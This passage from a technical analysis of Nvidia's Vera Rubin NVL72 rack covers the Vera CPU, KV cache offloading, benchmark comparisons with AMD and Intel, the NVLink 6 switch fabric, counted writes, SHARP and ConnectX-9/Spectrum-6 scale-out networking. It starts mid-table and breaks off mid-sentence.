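| Competing for all ten slots | 6 to 8 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| Five slots reserved for each | 5 | 4 | 9 |

When threads A and B compete for a core's slots, every slot is filled, but B may run at half speed whenever A is busy. Reserving slots for each thread leaves one slot unused, but B's speed no longer depends on A. A thread running alone can use the whole core.

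Current x86 server cores mostly let threads compete for the core's resources, although they also split some of their buffers. At Hot Chips, Nvidia said its own partition is static and performs as well overall as the traditional method, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Olympus suits static partitioning because its execution units come in pairs.

Partitioning probably reduces slowdowns from competing threads without eliminating them, since all threads still share the L3 cache and memory bandwidth. Nvidia claims in its datasheet that partitioning eliminates these slowdowns, but in its July post it claims only less interference. Operators can use an Arm feature called MPAM to limit how much L3 cache and memory bandwidth a program may use.

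### One compute die, six dies in all

Vera's package contains six dies. One holds all the cores, and this is the "single monolithic compute die" that Nvidia advertises. The others are smaller chiplets that hold the memory controllers and the input and output circuits. Nvidia split the CPU this way because it needed more silicon than fits on one die at the reticle limit, ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips. All six dies sit on an interposer, a base layer that carries the wiring between them. Grace had no separate chiplets for memory or input and output.

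The compute die also holds the L3 cache and the Scalable Coherency Fabric, the network that connects the cores to the cache, the memory controllers and the GPU link. The fabric can carry 3.4 TB/s, nearly three times the memory bandwidth. Data can reach a core from another core, or from any part of the L3 cache, without leaving the die, whereas in AMD's server CPUs it often has to travel from one die through a second to a third. Reading main memory on Vera, however, always involves another die.

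Vera also makes memory easier for programmers to manage. Large x86 servers can divide their memory into as many as 32 regions with different access times, according to the white paper, and programmers have to place data near the cores that use it. A server with two Vera CPUs has two regions.

Nvidia's best evidence for the single-die layout is a test of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks pages by their links. Vera ran it 29.3 times as fast with 32 cores as with one, while an AMD EPYC system's speed rose a bit over tenfold. The result can't be credited to the single die alone, because Vera also has more memory bandwidth and the graph prefetcher, both of which suit this algorithm.

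### Coherent memory and NVLink-C2C

Processors keep copies of recently used data in their caches. If the CPU changes a number, a GPU with an older copy could keep using the old value. In coherent memory, the hardware prevents this by updating or discarding outdated copies. Programs don't have to copy data back and forth just to keep the CPU and GPU consistent, and a GPU can read CPU memory directly at the address the CPU uses.

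NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) is the coherent link between the CPU and the two GPUs of a Superchip. Nvidia rates it at 1.8 TB/s for both directions combined, so data can move from CPU to GPU at no more than 0.9 TB/s. PCIe is the standard way to attach a GPU to a CPU, and a 16-lane connection of its latest generation carries 0.128 TB/s each way.

A full Superchip has this much memory:

1.5 TB + 2 × 288 GB ≈ 2.1 TB

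Nvidia lists 2 TB of memory for both the Superchip and the compute tray, but the tray figure is about half the actual amount. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* confirms that each tray holds two Superchips, so a full tray has about 4.2 TB.

The CPU and GPUs share an address space, but their memory differs in speed. A GPU reads its own HBM4 at 19.2 TB/s, more than 20 times the speed of its link to the CPU. CPU memory is too slow for data that the GPU rereads for every token, but it works well for data that the GPU won't use for the next few seconds.

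### Parking a KV cache in CPU memory

The KV cache of an agent that is waiting for a compiler is a good example. Moving it to CPU memory frees space on the GPU for another user, and the GPU fetches it when the agent returns. For DeepSeek-R1 with a context of 100,000 tokens, the best possible time is:

3.5 GB ÷ 0.9 TB/s ≈ 3.9 ms

That assumes one GPU has the full speed of the link and the CPU's memory to itself. When both GPUs load a cache at once, they read a total of 7 GB from memory that supplies at most 1.2 TB/s, which takes at least 5.8 milliseconds. The link may slow them further. Nvidia's datasheet gives 1.8 TB/s between Vera and "Rubin GPUs", and the plural suggests that the two GPUs share it. Each would then receive data at 0.45 TB/s and wait 7.8 milliseconds.

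Swapping caches uses more memory bandwidth than only loading them, because a busy GPU has to store one cache for each one it loads. NVLink-C2C can carry both at the same time in opposite directions, but reads and writes share the memory's peak bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s. If both GPUs swap a cache, 14 GB has to move through the memory, which takes 11.7 milliseconds at that peak and leaves no bandwidth for programs running on the CPU. Nvidia measured a lower bandwidth of 12.7 GB/s per core, or 1.12 TB/s for all 88 cores, at which the swap takes 12.5 milliseconds.

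Even this is much faster than recomputing the cache. At peak rates, one Rubin GPU would take about 1.6 seconds to prefill 100,000 tokens for R1, with the weights in NVFP4 and attention in FP8. Fetching the cache takes less than a hundredth of that time, and the GPU can keep serving other users during the transfer.

The 36 CPUs in a rack have up to 54 TB of memory, enough for about 15,000 of these caches if it held nothing else. That is more than twice as many as fit in the GPUs. Operators can move more caches to storage that BlueField-4 manages outside the tray.

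How much of the benefit comes from NVLink-C2C depends on the model. DeepSeek's compression makes R1's cache small enough that it would transfer in 27 milliseconds even over PCIe, a negligible delay for an agent that has just waited several seconds for a compiler. With conventional attention, the cache for the same context would take up about 200 GB and need 1.6 seconds to transfer over PCIe, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 seconds over NVLink-C2C.

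### Nvidia's benchmarks

In July 2026 Nvidia published results from SPEC CPU 2026, a standard collection of test programs. It compared two Vera CPUs with two 128-core AMD EPYC 9755 CPUs, using the same GNU compiler for both. The results count as estimates because the Vera system was not yet on sale.

Nvidia emphasized speed per core with all cores busy. On four workloads resembling agents' work, including Python and compiling code, Vera was up to 1.8 times as fast. At Hot Chips in August, the company repeated this figure and gave about 1.5 times for data processing, but stressed that these were proxies for real agents. The white paper also reports that Vera was 2.6 times as fast as AMD's Turin generation, which includes the 9755, in graph traversal, and 1.2 times as fast as an unnamed competitor in the database ClickHouse.

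The complete integer results were much closer. Vera scored 925 and the EPYC system 898, a lead of 3%. Dividing by the number of cores gives:

- Vera: 925 ÷ 176 ≈ 5.3 per core
- EPYC 9755: 898 ÷ 256 ≈ 3.5 per core

Vera is therefore 1.5 times as fast per core on average, and the 1.8 figure comes from tests that particularly suit it. ServeTheHome also found published results above 1,000 for EPYC 9755 systems with AMD's own compiler, and above 1,200 for EPYC models with more cores. Customers who want each agent to finish quickly need fast cores, while those who want to run as many sandboxes as possible need total throughput, where AMD was ahead.

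The choice of AMD's 9755 for the comparison also helped Nvidia. AMD's fastest cores are in its F models, which run at up to 5 GHz, about 20% faster than the 9755. ServeTheHome calculated that Vera would still outperform such a chip per core in every integer test.

AMD disputed Nvidia's account. One of its executives was "very happy" to see the results, Roach (2026) reported in *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results*. AMD has also claimed a 2.37-fold lead over Vera for its current chips in agent workloads, but its published method is weak. According to AMD's *methodology description*, its engineers measured Grace on the six workloads and multiplied the results by 1.63, Vera's average improvement over Grace in other tests by the Linux hardware site Phoronix, instead of running Vera itself.

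### Tests by others

Phoronix published the first outside results in May 2026. Vera was on average 63% faster than Grace, 10% faster than the 64-core EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. The EPYC result casts some doubt on Vera's advantage per core, because the 9575F, one of AMD's F models, has 27% fewer cores than Vera, although not every test uses all of a chip's cores. Nvidia also selected the tests and hosted them at its headquarters, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera CPU tested in common Linux benchmarks* pointed out.

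In October Phoronix tested a two-CPU Vera server on scientific programs. According to TweakPC's *NVIDIA*, the server did well in work that needs a lot of memory bandwidth and often beat Intel and AMD in performance per watt, though AMD was still faster in some programs. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center* reported that Vera had the best Python results of any CPU it compared and "unmatched memory bandwidth". It noted that no standard test yet measures a CPU's part in a complete agent task.

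Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026), of the University of Bristol, give the most detailed explanation of Vera's speed. *NVIDIA Vera* compares the chip with Grace, AMD's Turin and Intel's Granite Rapids, in tests ranging from small checks of single features to full scientific programs. Vera was the fastest in most of the programs. The researchers attribute this mainly to memory bandwidth, effective spatial multithreading and short memory delays, which supports Nvidia's own explanation. Vera trailed Intel and AMD in a few programs limited by floating-point arithmetic, work that Nvidia leaves to its GPUs. Nvidia lent the researchers early samples and hosted them at its headquarters, but they have published their code, so others can repeat the tests.

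*Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, November 2026) collects results from companies that had tried Vera for agents and databases. Nvidia chose which ones to present.

| Company | Work | Compared with | Result for Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Agentic coding | "Traditional CPUs" | 1.5 times as fast |
| DeepInfra | Coordinating agents | Best x86 CPU tested | Up to 2.2 times as fast |
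| DuckLabs | Database queries | Intel Xeon 6 | About 1.5 times as fast |
| Modal | Sandboxes, per core | Comparable x86 hardware | Up to twice the throughput |
| Daytona | Starting 1,000 sandboxes | x86 | 10.8 seconds instead of 88.4 |

Most of these agree with the SPEC results. Daytona's eightfold gain is much larger, so something besides core speed probably contributed, such as the two servers' memory capacity or storage.

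All of these tests measured Vera's own performance, not its effect on the GPUs beside it. They show that Vera is a fast server CPU, which would be useful even without Rubin, but not whether it makes an NVL72 produce more tokens than a good x86 CPU would. Oracle may soon have the hardware to study that. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reports that Oracle has offered Vera servers without GPUs since October and also plans clusters in which Intel Xeon 6 CPUs control Rubin GPUs.

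Vera may also become faster as developers tune software for it. Existing Arm programs run on it unchanged, and ClickHouse used the standard version of its software in its tests. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost* that Nvidia says tuning programs for its Olympus cores can improve performance by up to 39%.

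## The NVLink 6 Switch: making 72 GPUs act as one

When a language model runs across the 72 GPUs of a rack, the GPUs have to exchange data in nearly every layer. The NVLink 6 Switch carries this traffic. Each rack has 36 of these chips, and according to Aubrey they let software treat the rack as one large accelerator.

The 72 GPUs act as one in that each can read and write another's memory directly, but not at the speed of its own memory. A Rubin GPU reads its own memory at 19.2 TB/s but can receive at most 1.8 TB/s from all the other GPUs together. Programmers therefore keep weights and KV caches in the memory of the GPU that uses them, and send mostly small intermediate results over NVLink. For small transfers, latency (the delay before data arrives) can matter more than bandwidth.

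### One switch between any two GPUs

Engineers could connect 72 GPUs in several ways:

- A ring links each GPU to two neighbors. Data for the GPU on the opposite side has to pass through 35 others.
- A mesh arranges the GPUs in a grid and links each one to its nearest neighbors. In a grid of 8 by 9, data crosses 15 links between opposite corners.
- A hierarchical network has fast links within small groups and slower links between them. Nine HGX Rubin NVL8 boards would form one. By Chu and colleagues' figures, each GPU has 18 times as much bandwidth to the other seven on its board as to the rest.
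- An all-to-all fabric gives every pair of GPUs an equally short and equally fast path.

The NVL72's all-to-all fabric consists of nine switch trays with four switch chips each. Every GPU has 36 links, one to each chip, and every chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU. Data from any GPU therefore reaches any other through a single switch chip. A GPU sending data to only one other GPU can still use its full bandwidth by spreading the data over all 36 chips.

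The fabric can't prevent a bottleneck at the receiving GPU. If many GPUs send tokens to the same expert at once, they have to share the 36 links of the GPU that holds it.

### Bandwidth and the number of chips

Each link carries 50 GB/s in each direction, which gives each GPU:

36 links × 50 GB/s = 1.8 TB/s each way

Nvidia adds the two directions together and quotes 3.6 TB/s, twice Blackwell's figure. For the whole rack:

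72 GPUs × 3.6 TB/s ≈ 260 TB/s

A tray handles a ninth of this, or 28.8 TB/s. Chu and colleagues' analysis also gives 28.8 as the capacity of a single chip, but in terabits per second in one direction. A chip's 72 ports at 400 gigabits per second add up to 28.8 terabits, or 3.6 terabytes, per second.

These are launch figures. Nvidia lowered them in October 2026, so the transfer times below are best cases.

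The Blackwell switch chip has the same capacity, so doubling the bandwidth of every GPU took twice as many chips:

- Blackwell: 72 GPUs × 0.9 TB/s ÷ 3.6 TB/s per chip = 18 chips
- Rubin: 72 GPUs × 1.8 TB/s ÷ 3.6 TB/s per chip = 36 chips

Nvidia kept the switch chip's old capacity rather than doubling it. Chu and colleagues point out that this let the company make the switch as a single die, which is simpler.

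Rubin uses about 5,000 copper cables, the same number as Blackwell. Each pair of wires carries data in one direction on Blackwell, but on Rubin both ends transmit over the same pair at the same time, so their signals add up. Each end then subtracts its own signal from what it measures. If the GPU sends a signal of 3 and the switch sends 1, the wire carries 4, and the GPU subtracts its own 3 to recover the 1.

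The subtraction needs very precise timing. According to Chu and colleagues, a slight delay in the copy of the outgoing signal can make the link fail. Engineers had used the method between dies less than 5 millimeters apart, while Nvidia uses it over at least a meter of copper. The alternative was to use about 10,000 cables, and the 5,000 on Blackwell had already caused reliability problems.

### A token's trip to its experts

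In one of DeepSeek-R1's mixture-of-experts layers, a token takes this route:

1. The GPU that handles the user's conversation finishes the attention step. The router then picks eight of the layer's 256 experts for the token.
2. In the dispatch step, the GPU converts the token's 7,168 values to one byte each and writes a copy into the memory of each GPU that holds one of the chosen experts.
3. Those GPUs wait until the tokens for their experts have arrived, then run them through the experts' weights.
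4. In the combine step, each expert's GPU sends back 7,168 values at two bytes each.
5. The first GPU multiplies each of the eight results by a weight from the router, adds them up and goes on to the next layer.

If all eight experts are on other GPUs, the traffic per token and layer is:

- Dispatch: 8 × 7,168 × 1 byte ≈ 57 KB
- Combine: 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 115 KB

At 1.8 TB/s, the dispatch takes 0.03 microseconds and the combine takes 0.06. The latency is much longer. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia and ETH Zurich, found that a value written by one GPU in a Blackwell rack took 0.79 microseconds to reach another GPU's cache.

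If Rubin's latency is similar, a single user's token takes about 1.6 microseconds per layer to cross the network twice, compared with 1.3 microseconds to read an expert's weights from memory. More network bandwidth would hardly help this user.

Bandwidth becomes more important as the batch grows. At about 25 tokens per GPU, sending the dispatch data takes as long as the latency of one crossing. The combine step reaches that point at 12 tokens, because its data is twice as large.

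| Work on the rack | Tokens per GPU | Dispatch | Combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user | 1 (on one GPU) | 0.03 µs | 0.06 µs |
| Decode, moderate batch | 32 | 1.0 µs | 2.0 µs |
| Decode, memory full of long conversations | 80 | 2.6 µs | 5.1 µs |
| Prefill of 100,000 tokens | 1,389 | 44 µs | 88 µs |

In the third row, the transfers in all 58 layers add up to about 0.4 milliseconds per decode step. Reading the full memory takes 15 milliseconds, so neither the bandwidth nor the latency of NVLink has much effect on speed.

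Bandwidth matters most in prefill. The transfers for 100,000 tokens take 7.7 milliseconds over all layers, while the arithmetic would take about 22 milliseconds if the 72 GPUs shared it perfectly at their peak rates. On Blackwell, the same estimate gives 15 milliseconds of transfers and 78 of arithmetic. Communication grows from a fifth of the arithmetic time to a third because Nvidia doubled NVLink's speed but raised the peak arithmetic rate 3.5 times. Software can overlap the transfers with computation by working on one half of the batch while the other half is in transit, but Rubin's shorter computing time leaves less room for this.

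### Why connect 72 GPUs instead of eight

DeepSeek-R1 also fits on an NVL8 board, where its tokens would never have to leave the eight GPUs. But each GPU would then hold 32 of a layer's 256 experts, while on the NVL72 it holds three or four. In a batch large enough to use every expert, a GPU has to read the weights of all the experts it holds:

- NVL8: 32 experts × 25 MB ÷ 16 TB/s ≈ 50 µs per layer
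- NVL72: 4 experts × 25 MB ÷ 19.2 TB/s ≈ 5 µs per layer

Over 58 layers, the larger network saves about 2.6 milliseconds per decode step. It adds little latency because data crosses the network twice per layer in both systems. This part of the NVL72's lead would therefore come from network size rather than codesign.

DeepSeek's engineers made a related estimate for their own model in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They assumed that each GPU processes 32 tokens at a time and sends each token to nine experts, including the shared one. The last row applies their formula to Rubin.

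| Network | Bandwidth per GPU, each way | Dispatch and combine |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand at 400 Gb/s | 0.05 TB/s | 121 µs |
| NVLink in the GB200 rack | 0.9 TB/s | 6.7 µs |
| NVLink 6 | 1.8 TB/s | 3.4 µs |

From the first two rows, Zhao and colleagues calculated upper limits of 67 tokens per second per user on InfiniBand (a network type common in supercomputers) and about 1,200 on the GB200 rack. They call the second figure purely theoretical, and it leaves out latency, which they don't consider negligible at either speed. A delay of a few microseconds adds only a few percent to the 121-microsecond transfer on InfiniBand, but it can double the 3.4-microsecond transfer on the GB200 rack.

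### Counted writes

A GPU that receives data has to know when all of it has arrived. If it starts too early, it computes with old values. On Blackwell, the usual method has four steps:

1. The sender writes the data into the receiver's memory.
2. The sender executes a memory barrier, an instruction that makes it wait until all its earlier writes have taken effect.
3. The sender changes a flag, a small value in the receiver's memory.
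4. The receiver, which has been checking the flag over and over, sees the change and reads the data.

Without the barrier, the flag could arrive before some of the data. But the barrier adds delay, because the sender has to wait for confirmation before it can set the flag. The data, the confirmation and the flag therefore make three separate trips across the network, one after another.

Rubin's counted writes remove the last two crossings. Nvidia's July post says only that the receiving GPU tracks when a transfer is complete, but the name suggests how:

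1. The receiver knows how many writes to expect. One token's 7,168 bytes might arrive as 56 writes of 128 bytes.
2. The sender writes the data and continues with other work.
3. A counter at the receiver goes up with each write that arrives.
4. When the counter reaches 56, the receiver reads the data.

The order in which the writes arrive no longer matters, and the sender doesn't have to wait. ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that Nvidia presented the feature as a replacement for the memory barrier and said the feature helps most at high interactivity, when each user receives tokens quickly.

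At 0.79 microseconds per crossing, the Blackwell method takes about 2.4 microseconds plus the time to send the data. Counted writes would save 1.6 microseconds. That is about 3% of a 44-microsecond prefill transfer, but about two thirds of the transfer time in decode with one user, where the data takes 0.03 microseconds to send.

Zhao and colleagues' example gives an idea of the combined effect. They split each batch in two so that one half can compute while the other communicates, which makes four transfers per layer. If the computation is completely hidden, a layer takes:

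| | Sending data | Latency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 13.4 µs | 9.5 µs | 22.9 µs |
| Twice the bandwidth, same method | 6.7 µs | 9.5 µs | 16.2 µs |
| Twice the bandwidth, counted writes | 6.7 µs | 3.2 µs | 9.9 µs |

Doubling the bandwidth alone makes communication 1.4 times as fast. Adding counted writes raises this to 2.3 times. Counted writes help more when links are faster, because latency is then a larger share of the total time. These figures are calculated from Blackwell's latency, as Nvidia's post gives no measured latency for Rubin.

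### How much latency matters in practice

Ibarra and colleagues call counted writes "a huge deal" because Blackwell's NVLink latency is several times that of Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium AI chips. They give no latency figures for any of the three, so readers can't tell from the comparison whether Rubin has caught up.

NVLink is still faster than the networks between servers. Based on Shen and colleagues' measurements, a round trip between two Blackwell GPUs takes 2.2 microseconds. In *GPU-Initiated Communication*, Baydamirli, Ismayilov and colleagues (2026) measured 6.9 microseconds over a server network when the GPU controlled the network card, and 5.9 when a CPU core did. Even a minimal write took 4.0 microseconds to complete. Their tests used older ConnectX-7 cards, but the results show why engineers try to keep a model's experts within one rack.

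Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence that shorter delays speed up a real model. They studied the all-reduce, in which several GPUs add up their partial results and each receives the total. Models that split a matrix multiplication across GPUs often need one or two all-reduces in every layer. On a GB200 rack, a barrier across the GPUs took more than a microsecond, and many all-reduce programs use two barriers.

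The researchers removed these barriers with software. In one method, the sender packs eight bytes of data and an eight-byte flag into a single write, so they can't arrive separately. In another, the receiver fills its memory with a value that should never occur in the data and waits for the data to overwrite it.

For small messages on four GPUs, the new program took 2.37 microseconds, compared with 11.0 for the standard ring method in NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. The theoretical minimum on this hardware is 1.40 microseconds. Shen and colleagues then ran several language models with contexts of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens and a batch size of eight. The time between tokens fell by 7 to 13% on four GPUs and by 9 to 11% on eight.

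These results support Nvidia's case that latency is worth reducing, but they weaken the comparison with Blackwell because well-written Blackwell programs already avoid the barrier. Counted writes will therefore help those programs less than the table above suggests. The software methods have drawbacks that counted writes may avoid. Packing a flag with every eight bytes halves the useful bandwidth. The placeholder method requires the receiver to reset its memory after each use, and it fails if the placeholder appears in real data.

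### Adding numbers inside the switch

The switch chips can do part of an all-reduce themselves. Nvidia calls this SHARP, for Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol.

Suppose four GPUs have computed partial results of 3, 1, 4 and 2 for the same output, and all four need the total, 10. In a real model, each GPU has a list of thousands of such numbers. The GPUs can add them up in three ways:

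- Every GPU sends its whole list to the other three, and each adds up all four lists. This takes one step, but each GPU sends three lists' worth of data.
- Each GPU takes charge of a quarter of the positions. It collects that quarter from the others, adds it up and sends out the totals. Each GPU sends three quarters of a list twice, or 1.5 lists, in two steps.
- With SHARP, each GPU sends its list to the switch chips once. The chips add 3, 1, 4 and 2 and send 10 to all four GPUs.

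The saving grows with the number of GPUs:

| Method | Lists sent per GPU, 4 GPUs | Lists sent per GPU, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends to everyone | 3 | 71 |
| Each GPU adds up one part | 1.5 | 1.97 |
| SHARP, at best | 1 | 1 |

Compared with the second method, SHARP saves at most 33% of the traffic with four GPUs and 49% with 72. This agrees with Aubrey's figure of up to 50%. He also claims that SHARP can shorten tensor-parallel execution by up to 20%. Both savings depend on the model, how engineers divide it, how many GPUs take part and the NCCL settings.

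Each switch tray can perform 14.4 trillion FP8 operations per second, or 3.6 trillion per chip. This is far less than a GPU can perform, but it matches the speed of the links. Each chip receives up to 3.6 TB/s, or 3.6 trillion one-byte numbers per second, and needs about one addition for each, so more computing power in the switch would go unused.

In Shen and colleagues' tests on Blackwell with few GPUs, letting the switch copy data to all of them was sometimes slightly slower than having each GPU send its own copies. With more GPUs and larger messages, programs that let the switch add the numbers were usually the fastest.

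SHARP is less useful for expert traffic. The combine step also sums results, but only eight per token, and from a different set of GPUs each time. Zhao and colleagues consider such small, uneven sums hard to do in the network. They see more promise in the dispatch step, where a switch could copy a token to all its experts, so that a GPU would send 7 KB per token per layer instead of 57 KB. CoreWeave's DeepSeek-R1 test spread the experts widely over the GPUs, so its speed probably comes more from NVLink's bandwidth and latency than from SHARP.

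### AMD's Helios and Google's TPU pods

AMD's competing rack, Helios, has almost the same topology. It also joins 72 GPUs through a single layer of switches, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | AMD Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Switch trays | 9 | 6 |
| Switch chips | 36 | 12 |
| Links from each GPU to each chip | 1 | 3 |
| Bandwidth per GPU, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
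| Bandwidth lost if one tray fails | 11% | 17% |

AMD needs a third as many chips because each one has three times the capacity. Both racks can route traffic around a failed tray, and Nvidia's switch trays are also hot-swappable.

The main difference is the protocol, the rules the chips follow to exchange data. Nvidia owns NVLink, while AMD's Helios runs UALink, an open standard for connecting AI chips, over Ethernet. Tom's Hardware suggests that AMD chose Ethernet for the first systems because dedicated UALink switches weren't ready.

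Since the bandwidths are equal, latency may decide which network is faster for small transfers. Nvidia claimed at Hot Chips that its network has one-tenth the latency of Ethernet scale-up networks. AMD's key networking performance figures come from simulations, according to Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026). Neither company's figures can replace a test that runs the same model on both racks.

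Google made a different trade-off in its TPU pods. In Ironwood, the generation introduced in 2025, each chip links directly to six neighbors in a three-dimensional torus, a grid that wraps around at its edges. This design can connect 9,216 chips, far more than one layer of NVLink switches can, but data for a distant chip has to pass through others. In a block of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, data crosses about three links on average and six at most. This network suits expert traffic, which can go from any chip to any other, less well than traffic between neighbors.

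Even so, Ibarra and colleagues rate the TPU's latency as several times lower than Blackwell's. Latency can evidently be high even on a short path through one switch, because the chips at each end also take time to send data and confirm its arrival.

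## ConnectX-9 and Spectrum-6: joining racks into a cluster

NVLink 6 connects only the 72 GPUs of one rack, and many customers need far more. Nvidia says a planned Vera Rubin site in Japan will have 27,500 GPUs. That is about 380 racks. Data travels between racks over the slower scale-out network. Each GPU sends and receives data through two ConnectX-9 chips in its compute tray, and Spectrum-6 switches in separate racks pass the data from tray to tray.

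### How much slower the second network is

A ConnectX-9 chip carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction, so each GPU has:

2 × 800 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 0.2 TB/s each way

At launch, NVLink's 1.8 TB/s each way was nine times the speed of the scale-out network. The revised specification table lowers NVLink bandwidth per GPU from 3.6 TB/s to 3 TB/s, counting both directions. That is 1.5 TB/s each way, or 7.5 times the scale-out speed. The table also gives each GPU 0.45 TB/s of "networking bandwidth" across both directions, slightly more than its two ConnectX-9 chips provide. The figure fits if Nvidia also counts the tray's ninth 800 Gb/s port, which belongs to BlueField-4.

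DeepSeek-R1 fits in one rack, but it can show what happens when a mixture-of-experts model is spread over two. On average, four of a token's eight experts are then in the other rack. Sending a token to all eight and returning the results takes 172 KB per layer, so 86 KB has to cross the slower network:

- One rack: 172 KB ÷ 1.5 TB/s ≈ 0.11 µs per token and layer
- Two racks: 86 KB ÷ 0.2 TB/s ≈ 0.43 µs per token and layer

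The table adds this up over R1's 58 MoE layers. It assumes peak speeds and ignores latency.

| | One rack, 72 GPUs | Two racks, 144 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Decode step, 80 tokens per GPU: transfers | 0.5 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Prefill of 100,000 tokens: transfers | 9 ms | 17 ms |
| Prefill of 100,000 tokens: arithmetic | 22 ms | 11 ms |

Decode slows down little, because reading a full memory takes 15 milliseconds anyway. In prefill, the second rack halves the arithmetic time but nearly doubles the transfer time. Even if the two overlap perfectly, prefill takes 17 milliseconds instead of 22, so twice as many GPUs make it only 1.3 times as fast.

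Software can avoid most of this loss. A GPU can send one copy of the token to the other rack, where another GPU forwards it to the four experts over NVLink, adds up their results and returns a single sum. DeepSeek's software does something similar between servers. The slower network then carries about 22 KB per token per layer, and its transfers take roughly 4 milliseconds for the whole prefill. However, forwarding adds latency, and this network already has higher latency than NVLink.

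Operators can also run a separate copy of the model in each rack. The scale-out network then mainly moves KV caches, for example from a rack that does prefill to one that does decode. R1's 3.5 GB cache takes about 18 milliseconds to transfer at 0.2 TB/s. Large training runs can't keep racks this independent, because GPUs in hundreds of racks must regularly combine their adjustments to the weights.

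### What ConnectX-9 does

A network interface card, or NIC, connects a computer to a network. Nvidia calls ConnectX-9 a SuperNIC because it also controls how traffic enters the network. Its basic job is remote direct memory access (RDMA), which works like this:

1. A program tells the sending NIC which data to send and where in the other GPU's memory it should go.
2. The NIC reads the data from its own GPU's memory and cuts it into packets.
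3. The receiving NIC writes each packet to the right address in the other GPU's memory.
4. The receiving NIC confirms that the data has arrived.

Without RDMA, the operating systems at both ends would process the packets and copy the data through CPU memory, which would take longer and use CPU time.

According to Chu and colleagues, ConnectX-9 and its predecessor, ConnectX-8, both carry 800 Gb/s, but ConnectX-8 could do so through a single port only on InfiniBand. On Ethernet, it had to split the bandwidth between two 400 Gb/s ports. Vera Rubin doubles the bandwidth per GPU by using two ConnectX chips for each GPU instead of one.

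| | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| NICs per GPU | 1 ConnectX-8 | 2 ConnectX-9 |
| Bandwidth per GPU, each way | 800 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |
| Fastest Ethernet port | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| Path from GPU to NIC | Direct | Through the Vera CPU |

The change in the last row is a step backward from the GB300, where the GPU had its own PCIe connection to the NIC, which reduced latency. Rubin's PCIe connection carries 0.128 TB/s each way, too little for two NICs that together need 0.2 TB/s. Nvidia therefore sends the data over NVLink-C2C to the Vera CPU, which passes it to the NICs. When both GPUs of a Superchip use the network at full speed, this traffic takes up 0.4 of the link's 0.9 TB/s in each direction, leaving less for moving KV caches to and from CPU memory.

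The HGX Rubin NVL8 board has only one ConnectX-9 per GPU, so the NVL72 would have twice the scale-out bandwidth per GPU in a test that spans several machines. This is another difference unrelated to codesign.

ConnectX-9 also protects customers who share a cluster. It limits how fast each job can send data, so one customer's burst of traffic doesn't slow down the others. It can encrypt data in storage and, using the IPsec and PSP protocols, data moving between GPUs. It checks its own firmware when it starts and can prove to other machines that the firmware is genuine. Aubrey writes that these protections still allow "near-native network performance" but gives no measurements.

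### How congestion spreads

Suppose eight GPUs each send 1 MB to the same 800 Gb/s port at once, because their tokens are all routed to an expert on the GPU connected to it. Each sender transmits at 0.1 TB/s, so all 8 MB reach the switch within 10 microseconds. The port can accept only 1 MB in that time, so the other 7 MB wait in the switch's buffer.

If the buffer fills, an ordinary Ethernet switch discards packets, and the senders have to transmit them again. Lossless Ethernet avoids this by signaling neighboring switches and NICs to pause. But a pause can stop everything on a link, including data for GPUs that aren't busy. A ninth GPU sending 1 MB to an idle neighbor would normally need 10 microseconds, but it might need 80 if its data is stuck behind the queue. An MoE layer can't finish until its last token arrives, so one delayed transfer can hold up thousands of GPUs.

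Nvidia's first remedy for congestion is to pace the senders. Switches send traffic data to the NICs, and each of the eight senders slows to an eighth of its speed. This mainly helps traffic that isn't part of the congestion, such as the ninth GPU's. The eight senders' 8 MB still takes 80 microseconds because the receiving port is no faster, but the queue stays short and the ninth GPU finishes in 10 microseconds.

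Aubrey claims that this prevents congestion from forming. That can't be entirely true of a sudden burst, because a sender slows down only after it gets a signal. If the signal takes 5 microseconds to arrive, the buffer has to absorb the 3.5 MB that has piled up by then.

Spectrum-6's adaptive routing deals with a different kind of congestion, on the links between switches. Two racks usually have many equally good paths between them. Ordinary Ethernet typically assigns each transfer to a path using a fixed formula that ignores how busy the path is. If four large transfers are assigned randomly to four paths, each gets its own path only 9% of the time. On average, the busiest path carries 2.1 transfers, so the whole exchange takes about 2.1 times as long as it would if each transfer had its own path.

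An adaptive switch instead chooses the least busy path for each packet. Packets may then arrive out of order, which ordinary NICs handle badly, so the receiving NIC has to put each one in its correct place in memory. This is an example of codesign, because the switch can spread packets freely only if the NIC can do this.

### Nvidia's measurements

Aubrey's post includes a chart in which Spectrum-X, Nvidia's combination of Spectrum switches and ConnectX NICs, completes a variable all-to-all exchange three times as fast as "off-the-shelf Ethernet". In this kind of exchange, which occurs in MoE layers, every GPU sends a different amount of data to every other. The post doesn't give the number of GPUs, the message sizes or the switches in the comparison. A factor of three is plausible, since poor path selection alone can double the time and the effect grows with the number of paths. But the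 result depends heavily on which switches Spectrum-X is compared with, and other companies' switches can balance traffic too.

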